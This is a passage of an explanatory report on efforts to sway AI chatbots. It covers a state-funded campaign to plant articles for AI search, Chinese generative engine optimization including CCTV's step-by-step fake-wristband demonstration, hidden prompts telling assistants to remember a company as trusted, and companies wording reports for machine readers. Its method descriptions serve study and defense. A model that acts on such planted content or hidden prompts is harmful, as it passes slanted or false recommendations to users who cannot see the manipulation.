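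Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that Israel's effort was "anything but normal lobbying activity". He said he had never heard of any lobbying interest manipulating search results before. His objection is to the method, so it would apply even if every article were true.

The articles vary a good deal. One from Allyvia, which Clock Tower X (2025) filed that December, states that Israel bought $14.8 billion of American goods in 2024 and spends most of its American military aid in the United States. This is ordinary advocacy, and it is biased data rather than false data, because an opponent could describe the same aid as a cost to taxpayers and neither account would misstate a fact.

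Other material makes much stronger claims. Drop Site describes an article asserting that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another that casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old girl. SparkFire's text messages have promoted one of the campaign's YouTube videos, which claims that the story of suffering in Gaza was manufactured. That is false as a general claim, since the war has killed tens of thousands of people there. No one appears to have systematically fact-checked the network's hundreds of articles, so the proportion that is false is unknown.

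The campaign also makes its views seem more widely held than they are. If a chatbot cites Allyvia, Econora and Innovascope in one answer, a reader sees three organisations agreeing, although all three speak for the same government.

### A label that stays at the bottom of the page

Details of the campaign are public because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), passed in 1938. People who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government must register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and supply copies of what they distribute. Political work includes trying to influence any section of the American public on US policy or on a foreign country's interests. The law also requires a conspicuous statement on the material itself. Clock Tower X meets this requirement at the foot of each site, where it states that it distributes the material "on behalf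 of the State of Israel".

A person can scroll down to the legal notice in a page's footer, but a chatbot may never receive it. Chatbots that search the web usually work from excerpts that the search system selects to match the question, and a legal notice rarely matches. Programs that extract the main text of a web page also commonly discard menus and footers. Even if the model receives the notice, it has to condense several pages into a few sentences and may leave the notice out. A chatbot may also cite a copy of a campaign article that lacks the original footer. The Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that they cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles.

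When Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot didn't. But that question was about the site itself, which makes its ownership relevant. Someone who asks about military aid hasn't heard of Allyvia and has no reason to wonder who runs it. To find out, The Intercept points out, that person would have to ask for sources, click through to the site and scroll to the bottom of the page.

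As Israel's agent, Clock Tower X can meet its duties under FARA by labelling its pages and filing copies. The act doesn't require the chatbot company to repeat the label, because that company isn't working for Israel. A campaign can therefore obey the law completely and still reach people who never learn who paid for it. Chatbot companies could fix this without much technical difficulty by compiling a list of the sites identified in the filings and adding a note whenever an answer cites one.

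### Other programmes

Israel has since paid for a second such project. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which presents itself as a think tank, published more than 100 articles in less than a month in summer 2026, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. The American advertising firm Piro runs the institute for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, again through Havas. The filings include invoices totaling $900,000 for a wider communications project and another $100,000 for two months of work. Every headline is a question, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" A detection tool classified all three articles that 404 Media tested as AI-written. The site also had a file meant to help language models read it. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* traced the original version of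 this file to a company that sells generative engine optimization.

Tests of whether chatbots cite Hanover have produced conflicting results, as have those for Clock Tower X. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover's articles in answers about Gaza and antisemitism, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Reporters for Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and none used Hanover as a source.

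Piro's agreement with its client doesn't explicitly mention influencing AI, Common Dreams notes, although the firm advertises that service to other customers. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the work for Israel was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Without Piro's advertising, the filing would appear to describe ordinary public relations work. Similar work for other governments could go unnoticed if their filings are equally general.

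Russia also has documented plans of this kind, which the Social Design Agency drew up for the Kremlin. Israel's programme is the best documented, largely because Israel hired American firms to address Americans, which brought the work under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). A government that publishes from its own offices abroad, or hires contractors in a country with no such law, can do the same without leaving a public contract.

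## Sellers who plant product recommendations in chatbots

Ordinary companies, like Israel, pay for generative engine optimization (GEO). The companies want chatbots to recommend their boilers, coffee machines or fitness wristbands. Much of the evidence comes from China, where the state broadcaster CCTV exposed several GEO firms in March 2026 and showed chatbots recommending a wristband that did not exist.

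### Why a place in the answer is worth paying for

*留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) explains why sellers have moved from search engines to generative engine optimization (GEO), using the example of someone with 3,000 yuan (about $430) to spend on a robot vacuum cleaner. That shopper might once have spent half an hour reading reviews and looking for complaints, but can now ask a chatbot for three suitable models, with reasons.

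If 1,000 shoppers bought evenly from ten search results, each seller would make 100 sales. With only three chatbot recommendations, three sellers would make about 333 sales each and the other seven none. Real shoppers don't divide evenly, and many still check elsewhere, but a seller has more to gain from a place on a short list than on a long one.

One salesman of generative engine optimization (GEO) told CCTV that people trust a chatbot's answer because they don't know it is an advertisement, and that a rival's product may be worse but still get the AI's recommendation.

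Sellers who plant recommendations in chatbots can already reach a large audience. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 155 million weekly users in December 2025, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The software company Adobe reported that traffic from AI services to retail sites rose almost sevenfold in 2025, according to CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?*

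### From clear writing to invented doctors

A company that uses GEO honestly publishes true information about its products in a form that chatbots can easily find and summarise. This can help shoppers as well as the company. A small manufacturer with a good product may have few reviews and no money for big advertising campaigns, so chatbots would otherwise rarely mention it. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报, found that many of the keenest buyers of GEO are smaller and newer brands in this position.

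Dishonest GEO firms invent reports, experts and rankings. They spread the articles across small websites and personal accounts for between ten and several tens of yuan each, according to *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (宋 and 王, 2026).

Much of the trade falls between the two. *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* (陈, 2026) reports that a leading GEO firm assured its reporter that it published nothing false, but also offered to bury complaints about slow service under large numbers of positive articles, or to get the complaints deleted if the client authorised it. Every remaining article could be accurate, but the data would be biased, and a chatbot that summarised it would give a misleading picture of the company.

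GEO mostly works through retrieval. Lian Yunbo, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the Beijing newspaper that it is like giving the chatbot a reference room that someone has already stocked, where a claim repeated many times can look like a consensus.

### A wristband that did not exist

Every year on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, CCTV airs an evening programme about companies that cheat their customers. For the 2026 programme, someone from the industry showed CCTV reporters how GEO works. 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reproduces CCTV's text, which gives the clearest step-by-step account.

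The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and invented a fitness wristband called Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. The program wrote more than a dozen promotional articles with fake user feedback and a fake rating that ranked the wristband first in its industry. The insider then tested chatbots at two points.

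| Articles published | Time | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two hours after publication | What is the Apollo-9 like? | One chatbot described it and repeated the invented features |
| 11 more: 8 "expert" reviews, 2 rankings, 1 user review | After three days of further publishing | Recommend a smart health wristband | Two chatbots recommended it, near the top of their lists |

The insider therefore published 13 articles. Other accounts differ mainly because they merge the two tests. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that two chatbots recommended the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. By then the program had written a dozen articles, but the insider had published only two. The result after two hours was also only a description of the product, which the question had named, and not a recommendation. Search Engine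 Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes the two batches correctly but says the whole process took hours. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) agrees with CCTV's text on the two hours, the three days and the 11 further articles.

China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, correctly gives the interval as three days but links the demonstration to hidden instructions for AI assistants. CCTV's text mentions only published articles.

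The test after two hours is less impressive than the later one. Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so a chatbot that searched for the name would find little except the insider's articles, an extreme case of a data void. In the later test, the invented wristband had to compete with real ones that have thousands of genuine reviews, and it still came near the top of two lists.

CCTV didn't name the chatbots or say how many it had tried, how often the insider had asked, or how many answers left the wristband out. The two chatbots that recommended it could have been the only two tried, or two of twenty. The demonstration therefore shows that fabricated articles can get an invented product recommended, but not how often this works.

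ByteDance said afterwards that such systems had not affected Doubao, and Alibaba said they had not affected the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the wristband, because the articles influence answers through retrieval and don't change the model itself. The Star reports that some users still got recommendations for the Apollo-9 a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots later described it as fictional. By then, news coverage of the hoax had filled the data void.

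### How many sales repay the fee

Three months of generative engine optimization (GEO) costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan on Chinese shopping sites, according to figures China Media Project cites from the news outlet Sixth Tone. One firm charged 3,600 yuan for a single keyword and promised results within seven working days, Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* for the business outlet Yicai. Listed companies that want to shape what chatbots tell investors pay more, roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, according to Caixin Global's *How gamed AI answers can lead investors astray* (2026).

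A seller recovers the fee when the profit on extra sales matches it. The profits per sale in this table are invented.

| Product | Profit per sale | Extra sales to repay 3,600 yuan | Extra sales to repay 32,800 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness wristband | 60 yuan | 60 | 547 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 600 yuan | 6 | 55 |
| Industrial boiler | 20,000 yuan | 1 | 2 |

The vacuum cleaner company needs about one extra sale a fortnight to repay the cheapest package, and the wristband company needs about six a day to repay the most expensive one. GEO should therefore appeal most to companies that make a large profit on each sale. As expected, one of the known customers is a boiler maker in Qingdao, which bought a six-month package. The Star reports that the company topped several chatbots' lists of recommended boilers during that time, but not whether it sold more boilers.

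Generative engine optimization (GEO) firms usually check whether a chatbot mentions the client before and after a campaign, rather than measuring sales. If the client now appears, they count the campaign as a success. But chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the client can appear even when the campaign changed nothing.

Estimates of the trade's size differ too widely to be much use, probably because the firms behind them are counting different things. Lv gives a figure of 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) for China in 2025, from the research firm iiMedia. Thanh Niên's *Vụ 'đầu độc AI' gây phẫn nộ ở Trung Quốc* cites about $36 million, from another firm, Analysys. At 3,600 yuan per keyword each quarter, the larger sum would buy 2.4 million keywords for a year and the smaller about 17,000.

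### Hidden prompts from 31 companies

Some companies try to influence an individual user's assistant instead of the web pages it reads. Many assistants now store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of hidden prompts that instructed assistants to remember a particular company as a trusted source. If such a prompt worked, the user might get slanted recommendations for weeks without knowing why.

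Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some reports confuse the two counts and give the number of companies as 50. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial services.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't give a success rate. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The study's most alarming example, in which a finance director commits millions to a cloud supplier on a manipulated assistant's advice, uses a fictitious supplier, and the study identifies no real purchase of this kind.

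The study also can't show how common the practice is, because it covered links in email, not the whole web. Microsoft sells protection against these attacks, which gives it some reason to stress the danger. But free tools make the attempt very cheap, so a company might well try it even if it expected most assistants to ignore the prompt.

### When competitors pay too

The founder of the company behind Liqing, whom CCTV identifies only as Li, said every business poisons chatbots while hoping that others won't. He gave the example of phone makers, which compete for five or at most ten places in an answer. A brand that already spends 100 million yuan a year on advertising, he said, can easily spare a few million for GEO.

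Suppose two companies make equally good vacuum cleaners and share 100 sales a quarter from chatbot users, with a profit of 600 yuan on each. If only one of them pays 3,600 yuan for GEO, it gets 70 of the sales. If both pay, they are back to 50 each. One company's quarterly profit, in yuan, is then:

| | Competitor doesn't pay | Competitor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't pay | 30,000 | 18,000 |
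| Company pays | 38,400 | 26,400 |

Paying is better for the company whatever its competitor does. Both therefore pay, and each earns 26,400 yuan instead of the 30,000 it would have earned if neither had paid. The GEO firm collects 7,200 yuan, and the shoppers buy the same machines as before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An honest company can pay for truthful GEO, but it still competes with companies that invent their reviews. It may also have to defend itself, since Li said his system could be used to smear a competitor. The pressure to invent reviews is weaker when customers buy repeatedly, because a company that uses false praise to sell bad machines will lose them.

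All of this depends on GEO bringing in enough extra sales. If paying for it sold only three more vacuums, the company would earn 1,800 yuan more and spend 3,600, so it would do better not to pay. A company can't easily find out whether GEO would bring in enough sales, and the firms selling it have a reason to exaggerate. One of them told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a client in the top three on any platform. If ten vacuum makers hired it for that, at least seven wouldn't get what they were promised. The firm also said that chatbots change every week, so clients must keep publishing to hold their place. That claim benefits the firm, because those clients would also have to keep paying.

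### Health products

Bad advice about health can do far more harm than bad advice about vacuum cleaners, and health companies seem especially keen to buy GEO. A GEO specialist told the Beijing newspaper that demand is strong from sellers of health and physiotherapy products, among others, because profits are high and industry standards are immature.

Shoppers also find these products hard to judge. Most people can tell whether a vacuum cleaner picks up dust, but not whether a blood pressure monitor is accurate. The World Internet Conference (2026), an organisation based in China, describes people who let a language model compare such monitors. Some of the material planted for chatbots quotes invented doctors from leading hospitals, who are most persuasive to people who can't check the claim.

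The Apollo-9 was itself a health product. Its invented features included a blood glucose monitor that didn't pierce the skin, and the chatbot that described it after two hours said it was suitable for middle-aged and older people. If a company had sold a real wristband with the same false claim, someone with diabetes might have used its readings to decide how much insulin to take.

Law and finance carry similar risks. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition law scholars at Nankai University, discuss law firms that invent rankings or case numbers. A client who picks such a firm may pay too much or act too late to protect a legal right.

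### Fines, filters and a voluntary standard

Chinese law already prohibited much of this when CCTV broadcast its report. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a commentary from a network of advertising lawyers, explains that China's Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisements to be identifiable, and that its Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers invented reputations. Chen and Zhu add that regulators can punish an invented ranking without proving that a chatbot repeated it or that anyone believed it. They need evidence of an effect only if they also accuse the company of disrupting the chatbot's operation.

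On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI, including data poisoning, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】網信辦就AI應用亂象開展四個月整治行動，關注AI數據投毒等問題* (2026). 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over 6 million pieces of content. These totals cover everything from unregistered models to missing labels on AI-generated content, so they are a poor measure of action against GEO.

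In June the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined a GEO firm 50,000 yuan for claiming an invented 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate on its website. A small firm in Shenzhen received the same fine for inventing industry scores and posting them on several social platforms, according to IT之家's October report *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*.

A GEO firm with 200 clients each paying the lowest quarterly price would take in 720,000 yuan a quarter, so a 50,000 yuan fine would cost it about 7% of that. Fining clients could have a greater effect. If a vacuum cleaner company faced a 5% chance of the same fine, its expected penalty would be 2,500 yuan, and it would need 11 extra sales instead of six to justify the cheapest package. But in both known cases, the regulator fined the GEO firm.

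The trade has also tried to regulate itself. More than ten companies signed a code of conduct the day before the broadcast, and in September China's advertising industry issued a voluntary five-part standard that defines GEO, covers how to measure results and what contracts may promise, and distinguishes optimization from manipulation. Search Engine Journal suggests that legitimate agencies wanted to save the GEO label and act before the government imposed stricter rules. The Beijing newspaper had found in June that the business was continuing, but firms that used to offer to influence chatbots' answers now described their service as "source management" and more accurate awareness of a brand.

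AI companies have announced changes of their own. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant now has protections against hidden prompts. DeepSeek added software that looks for suspicious material as the company collects and prepares data. On 17 October it also opened a search service to developers that it says filters out GEO manipulation and poor AI-written text.

Several Chinese experts want chatbots to rely more on approved sources, and one proposed an official "white list". Such limits would make it harder to plant recommendations for an invented wristband, but they would also keep some small companies' honest reviews out of chatbots' answers. In China they would have political effects too. China Media Project points out that officials also use the language of poisoning for ideas they consider hostile, and that a real danger to consumers can help justify wider control of information.

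### How far the comparison with search engines holds

Search engines faced a similar problem and contained much of it. Sellers once used repeated keywords and link farms to push worthless pages to the top of search results. The search companies learned to demote many of these pages, because users would otherwise have gone elsewhere. AI companies have the same motive. 寻空 notes that dishonest GEO exploits chatbots' poor judgement, so it should become less profitable as chatbots get better at checking facts. A chatbot could, for example, detect that 11 glowing reviews of an unknown wristband had appeared within three days, or that no shop sold it.

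The best-known Chinese precedent involves the search engine Baidu. In 2014 Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer, found a hospital near the top of its search results. He spent nearly 200,000 yuan on treatment there and died. An investigation found that the hospital had outsourced the department that treated him and that the therapy it advertised was obsolete abroad. The case led to rules that require search companies to label paid results as advertising.

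Baidu sold such placements itself, so it knew which results to label. A GEO customer pays an outside firm, and the chatbot company may not know about the payment, so a labelling rule would be harder to apply to chatbots. But the chatbot company earns nothing from the planted articles, so it has more reason to remove them than Baidu had to turn away paying hospitals.

Regulators also have a harder job with chatbots. Anyone can look up a search ranking and show it to an official, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different recommendations. Chen and Zhu recommend repeated tests over time, along with records of what the GEO firm published and when. Deleting the original article may not be enough, because copies can remain on other sites. Hidden prompts are even harder to trace because the evidence is in one user's assistant.

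Chatbots also make it easier to skip the checks that once protected search engine users. A shopper who opens several search results may notice that two reviews use the same sentences, but a chatbot's summary hides the repetition. Some users still check. A Beijing travel saleswoman told The Star that she uses Doubao and DeepSeek to compare hotels and then looks at the official websites.

Filters will probably work better for phones than for boilers, which have fewer genuine reviews. Their success also depends heavily on which sources chatbots use. Chen's newspaper report on the CCTV programme describes documents from two leading GEO firms, which show that Chinese chatbots draw heavily on a handful of platforms where almost anyone can publish. One of these platforms, the video app Douyin, belongs to ByteDance, which could compare suspicious accounts there with the sources that Doubao cites.

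寻空 points out that DeepSeek's October announcement doesn't prove its filter works. Researchers could test the filter by making up another wristband, publishing 13 articles about it and asking the chatbot for recommendations many times, with the filter on and off.

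## Company disclosures written for machine readers

Listed companies promote their shares as well as their products, and software is now used to evaluate both. American law requires these companies to publish annual and quarterly reports. Most also hold a quarterly conference call where executives present the results and answer analysts' questions. Many investment firms run the reports and calls through programs that score their tone. An executive who knows this can choose words that score well without changing any figures in the accounts.

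### What a better score is worth

The simplest scoring programs count words. Suppose an annual report has 40,000 words, and 800 of them are on a list of negative words such as "loss" and "decline". Its negative score is 2%. If the company replaces 200 of those words with neutral ones, the score falls to 1.5%, although the business hasn't changed.

Newer programs use language models that account for context. AlphaSense (2026), which sells research software to investors, scores the balance of positive and negative language in executives' calls from −100 to +100. It markets the scores as an early warning, because executives' language often changes before their official forecasts do.

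A better score can raise the share price if enough investors trade on it. Executives often receive part of their pay in shares, so they gain directly. A company that sells new shares to raise money gains too. To raise $100 million at $20 a share, it must issue 5 million shares. If the price is 1% higher, it can issue about 50,000 fewer, worth about $1 million, so the existing owners keep a larger stake in the company.

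Executives' words can also decide bets on Kalshi, an American exchange that sells contracts on future events. Some of these contracts pay a dollar if a company's executives say a particular word on their next call. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) studied 70,231 such contracts and found that a language model could help forecast the words. Trading a week before the call, whenever the model's forecast differed from the market's, earned 5.4 cents per contract after fees. An executive wouldn't need a forecast, because they could simply say the word. Vatsal studied forecasting, not cheating, so this is evidence only of a motive.

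### Who downloads the reports

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated whether companies change their language when they expect machines to process it. They give the example of Luke Ellis, chief executive of the Man Group, a hedge fund company that itself trades with AI. Ellis took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up and that could affect his company's share price.

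For wider evidence, the researchers used the public archive of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Its logs record the internet address behind each request for a report. The researchers classed an address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day, or if it was listed in the logs as a web crawler. They then counted each report's machine downloads in the first seven days after publication.

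Cao and colleagues found that machine downloads of company reports rose more than 450-fold, from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. They treat this count as an upper limit on machine readership, because a program may download a report that nobody analyses. But they found that trading began sooner after publication when a report had more machine downloads, especially if its format was easy for a program to process. This suggests that some of the downloads fed trading decisions.

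The format of the reports also varied with their readership. The researchers scored machine readability on five features, including how easily a program can separate tables from text and extract numbers. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. If both measures follow a bell curve, a company that moves from the middle to the top sixth for expected machine downloads would rise from the middle to about the 60th percentile for readability. Other downloads had no meaningful link with readability.

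### Two lists of negative words

Companies with many machine readers might use fewer negative words because they are doing well. To distinguish this explanation from writing for machines, Cao and colleagues compared two word lists.

The older list comes from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary, which researchers had long used to measure how text sounds to human readers. It lists ordinary accounting terms such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents, which became a standard tool in research and industry.

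A company with good news should use fewer negative words from both lists, while one that writes for scoring software should cut mainly the words on the finance list, and only after that list was published. Cao and colleagues presented results from about 158,500 reports in 2020. The table shows how machine downloads relate to negative words within the same company over time. A negative number means reports with more machine downloads contained fewer negative words.

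| Words counted | Before the finance list | After the finance list |
|---|---|---|
| Negative on the finance list | −0.019 | −0.069 |
| Negative on the Harvard list | −0.008 | +0.021 |
| Finance list minus Harvard list | −0.011 | −0.090 |

The link for the finance list became more than three times as strong. The link for the Harvard list turned slightly positive, perhaps because some writers replaced words on the finance list with negative words that appear only on the Harvard list.

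The timing supports this explanation. Until 2010, the gap between the two measures changed in much the same way at companies with many machine downloads and at those with few. After 2011 the two groups diverged. Any other cause would have had to appear at about the same time, affect mainly companies with many machine downloads, and lead them to drop words on one list but not the other.

The change in a single report is small. If the figures are percentages of a report's words, a difference of 0.05 in a 40,000-word report is 20 words. A human reader would hardly notice the difference, but a program that ranks thousands of reports might detect it.

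Companies with more machine downloads also cut back on words from four other lists by Loughran and McDonald, which covered lawsuits ("claimant", "tort"), uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency"), weak commitment ("possibly", "could") and strong commitment ("always", "must"). Frequent use of such words predicts trouble, such as lawsuits or fraud, or lower share returns soon afterwards.

### Newer software and executives' voices

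In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that interprets each word in its context. A company that wants a better score from BERT has no published list to consult, but it can run a draft through similar software and revise it. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that some investor relations departments already do this.

The SEC download data ended in 2017, so the researchers used two other measures of machine readership. One was the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The other was the supply of people with IT degrees where a company's investors were headquartered. Most investment firms chose their headquarters before AI mattered to them, so this second measure is less likely to reflect something about the companies they own. After 2018, negative tone, as scored by BERT, fell more in the disclosures of companies that scored higher on these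 measures.

The researchers also used software to score executives' voices for positivity and excitement in 43,462 recordings of conference calls by 3,290 companies between 2010 and 2016. Executives sounded more positive when their companies had more machine downloads, but the link with excitement was much weaker. Executives sounded slightly less positive when other downloads were higher. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of word lists because there was no single date on which a new scoring method became public.

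Voice coaching may have limits. Swedroe's *When Voice Adds to Earnings-Call Sentiment* describes David Pope's June 2026 study of 41,395 calls, which found that vocal delivery added information to a score based on the words alone, especially when the words were negative. If executives could fully control how they sound, investors would probably have learned less from their voices.

### Who changes their wording most

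Cao and colleagues built a simple model of the choice a company faces. The company gains from a higher share price, but misleading language exposes it to lawsuits and damages its reputation. It also pays for the technology that makes its reports easier for machines to process. The gain grows with the number of machine traders, because more trades then depend on tone. The model is similar to the earlier calculation for a single manipulation, with shareholders' lawsuits as the penalty.

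The results fit the model. Companies that would soon need outside finance cut more of the words on the finance list and published in more machine-friendly formats. Companies at higher risk of being sued were more restrained.

These differences also explain why tone can remain somewhat informative. If positive wording had no downside, every company would use it and investors would learn to ignore it. When only some companies have a strong reason to improve their tone, investors can't correct for it by taking the same amount off every score. One company may have cut its negative words because it is about to sell shares, while another with the same score has good news.

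### Deception or adaptation

None of this shows that companies lied. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that companies have long tried to present themselves well to human readers without open dishonesty. A report can be biased without being false if it states the correct loss but describes it in words that a program doesn't count as negative.

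Some of the changes help investors as well as companies. A table that software can extract correctly saves them work and reduces errors. Removing a word can also make a score more accurate. An insurer may use "claimant" for a customer whose roof has leaked, and a program that counts the word as a sign of legal trouble will score the report wrongly.

Clarification alone doesn't easily explain the pattern across companies. An insurer that only wanted to prevent misreadings would have much the same reason to do so in any year, because its customers don't change when it needs to raise money. The restraint of companies at risk of lawsuits also suggests that their managers see some of the wording as hard to defend in court. Companies probably both clarified and slanted their disclosures, though the slanting seems to have been mostly mild.

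To establish that investors lost money, researchers would also have to show that the altered wording raised share prices above what later results justified. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, provides indirect evidence about human analysts. He used a language model to change the tone of the presentations in earnings calls while keeping every number, then fed the new versions to models trained to predict analysts' forecasts and companies' actual earnings.

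Swedroe reports in *Corporate Narratives Shape Analyst Expectations* that more optimistic wording raised predicted analyst forecasts by 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) but predicted earnings by only 26. More talk of uncertainty lowered predicted forecasts by 9 basis points and predicted earnings by 41. Analysts seem to give optimism too much weight and uncertainty too little. If so, a company that removes words of doubt hides a warning to which analysts already give too little weight. These figures come from simulated responses, not from forecasts that real analysts made after reading altered calls.

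### Writing for language models

The study by Cao and colleagues covers word lists, voice software and an early language model. Investors now use systems that can summarise a whole report and answer questions about it. Replacing 20 words should affect these systems less. Semafor's *CEOs are stressed out* describes how Hudson Labs, an AI company, searched call transcripts for coded phrases such as "out of our control" and ignored explicit mentions of stress.

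But language models have weaknesses that word counters don't. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes an exercise that Bradford Levy runs at the University of Chicago. His students try to get a more favourable response from an AI model only by moving paragraphs or sections of a company's report. This can work because some models are less likely to use material in the middle of a long document. A word counter would give the rearranged report the same score. Other students then try to undo the bias, so investors who expect the trick may be able to counter it.

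Bloomberg Government also reports that some companies already write their reports so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. It doesn't name the companies, so readers can't check how common or successful the practice is.

In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem describes trying to measure the practice with ChatGPT and Gemini. The models scored 80 MD&As, the sections of annual reports in which management explains the results, published by 20 large American companies between 2021 and 2024. One score measured how well a text suited machines, and the other measured signs of manipulation, such as cheerful language alongside poor results. The first score rose steadily over the period, and companies with weak finances scored higher for manipulation. By 2024, more than 60% of the companies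 scored high on both.

The sample is small, and the scores can't show why anyone wrote as they did. A careful legal department would also produce the consistent structure and impersonal tone that Bar-Hava treats as signs of writing for machines. The two models' scores usually agreed, but both models may make the same errors in identifying such writing.

Another study, *More Than Human*, gives some reason to doubt that AI has made reports more deceptive. It examines AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. This language was more positive than the rest but didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. Managers with stronger reasons to distort the market's view tended to use less of it. However, the study concerns companies that use AI to write, and a company can tailor its disclosures to AI models without doing so.

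Some companies may disclose less when investors rely on AI. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu models investors who use an AI system that sometimes makes up information. Because of these fabrications, investors can't be sure what a company's silence means, which makes it easier for the company to withhold information. Investors also discount mildly good news, so companies benefit less from publishing it. The model predicts that companies will withhold more as investors use more AI, and Bertomeu reports that companies' behaviour after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits this prediction.

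Advice to companies is easier to document than manipulation. DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026) and IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) both advise companies that want language models to use their documents. Much of this advice concerns format. In *Study: AI-Optimised Reporting*, from the Austrian university USTP, ChatGPT used outside sources in 24% of cases when a company's report was a PDF, but in only 7% when it was a web page. Publishing accounts as a web page can therefore make the answers investors get from AI more accurate.

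### Whether the models see through it

Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed language models irrelevant images and then asked them to choose between a safe and a risky investment. Positive images made the models choose the risky investment 16.8 percentage points more often but had little effect on their estimates of the chance that it was a good one, so an investor who checked only the estimates would have missed the bias.

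Slanted questions can also affect a model's answer. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, from a professional body for investment analysts, reports that the way a prompt was framed changed models' judgements, most consistently about investment losses and client retention. Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to prevent it. Giving the model both a positive and a negative view worked best, and using a second model to detect and rewrite slanted prompts also helped in most cases.

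Neither study used slanted company reports. They make it plausible that an upbeat report could tilt a model's investment advice, but they don't show how large the effect would be or whether it would persist if the model also compared the report with the accounts. Researchers could test this directly by giving several models the original and a slanted version of the same report, with identical figures, and comparing their recommendations.

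### Planted answers for investors

An investor who asks a chatbot about a company may get an answer drawn from pages the company never had to file with a regulator. In an account published by Caixin Global in August 2026, an executive at a leading generative engine optimization (GEO) firm said that listed companies, their public relations advisers and GEO firms now meet before results come out. The GEO firm records how chatbots answer the questions investors are likely to ask, then plants material that supports the company's preferred story, much as it would to market a product.

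The quarterly fee of roughly 50,000 yuan is about 0.001% of the value of a 5 billion yuan company, so even a tiny rise in the share price would be worth more to shareholders than the fee.

The GEO firms reportedly guarantee that 80 to 90% of investors who ask AI about a company's results will see the tailored version, but no independent test supports this sales promise. The executive doesn't identify any investor who bought shares because of a planted answer, or any share price that moved because of one. The account is reasonable evidence that companies pay for such attempts, but weak evidence that the attempts work.

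Zhao Binghao, a law professor, told Caixin that China's advertising and competition laws don't clearly settle who is liable for GEO abuse or what the penalties should be. Some chatbot companies have started to act on their own. Tencent filters the sources for its Yuanbao chatbot, and Alibaba is testing fact-checking in Qwen. Investors can protect themselves by comparing several chatbots and asking for sources, but the chatbots may agree only because they draw on the same planted pages. For questions about published results, the company's audited accounts are a better check.

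### A false tweet in 2013

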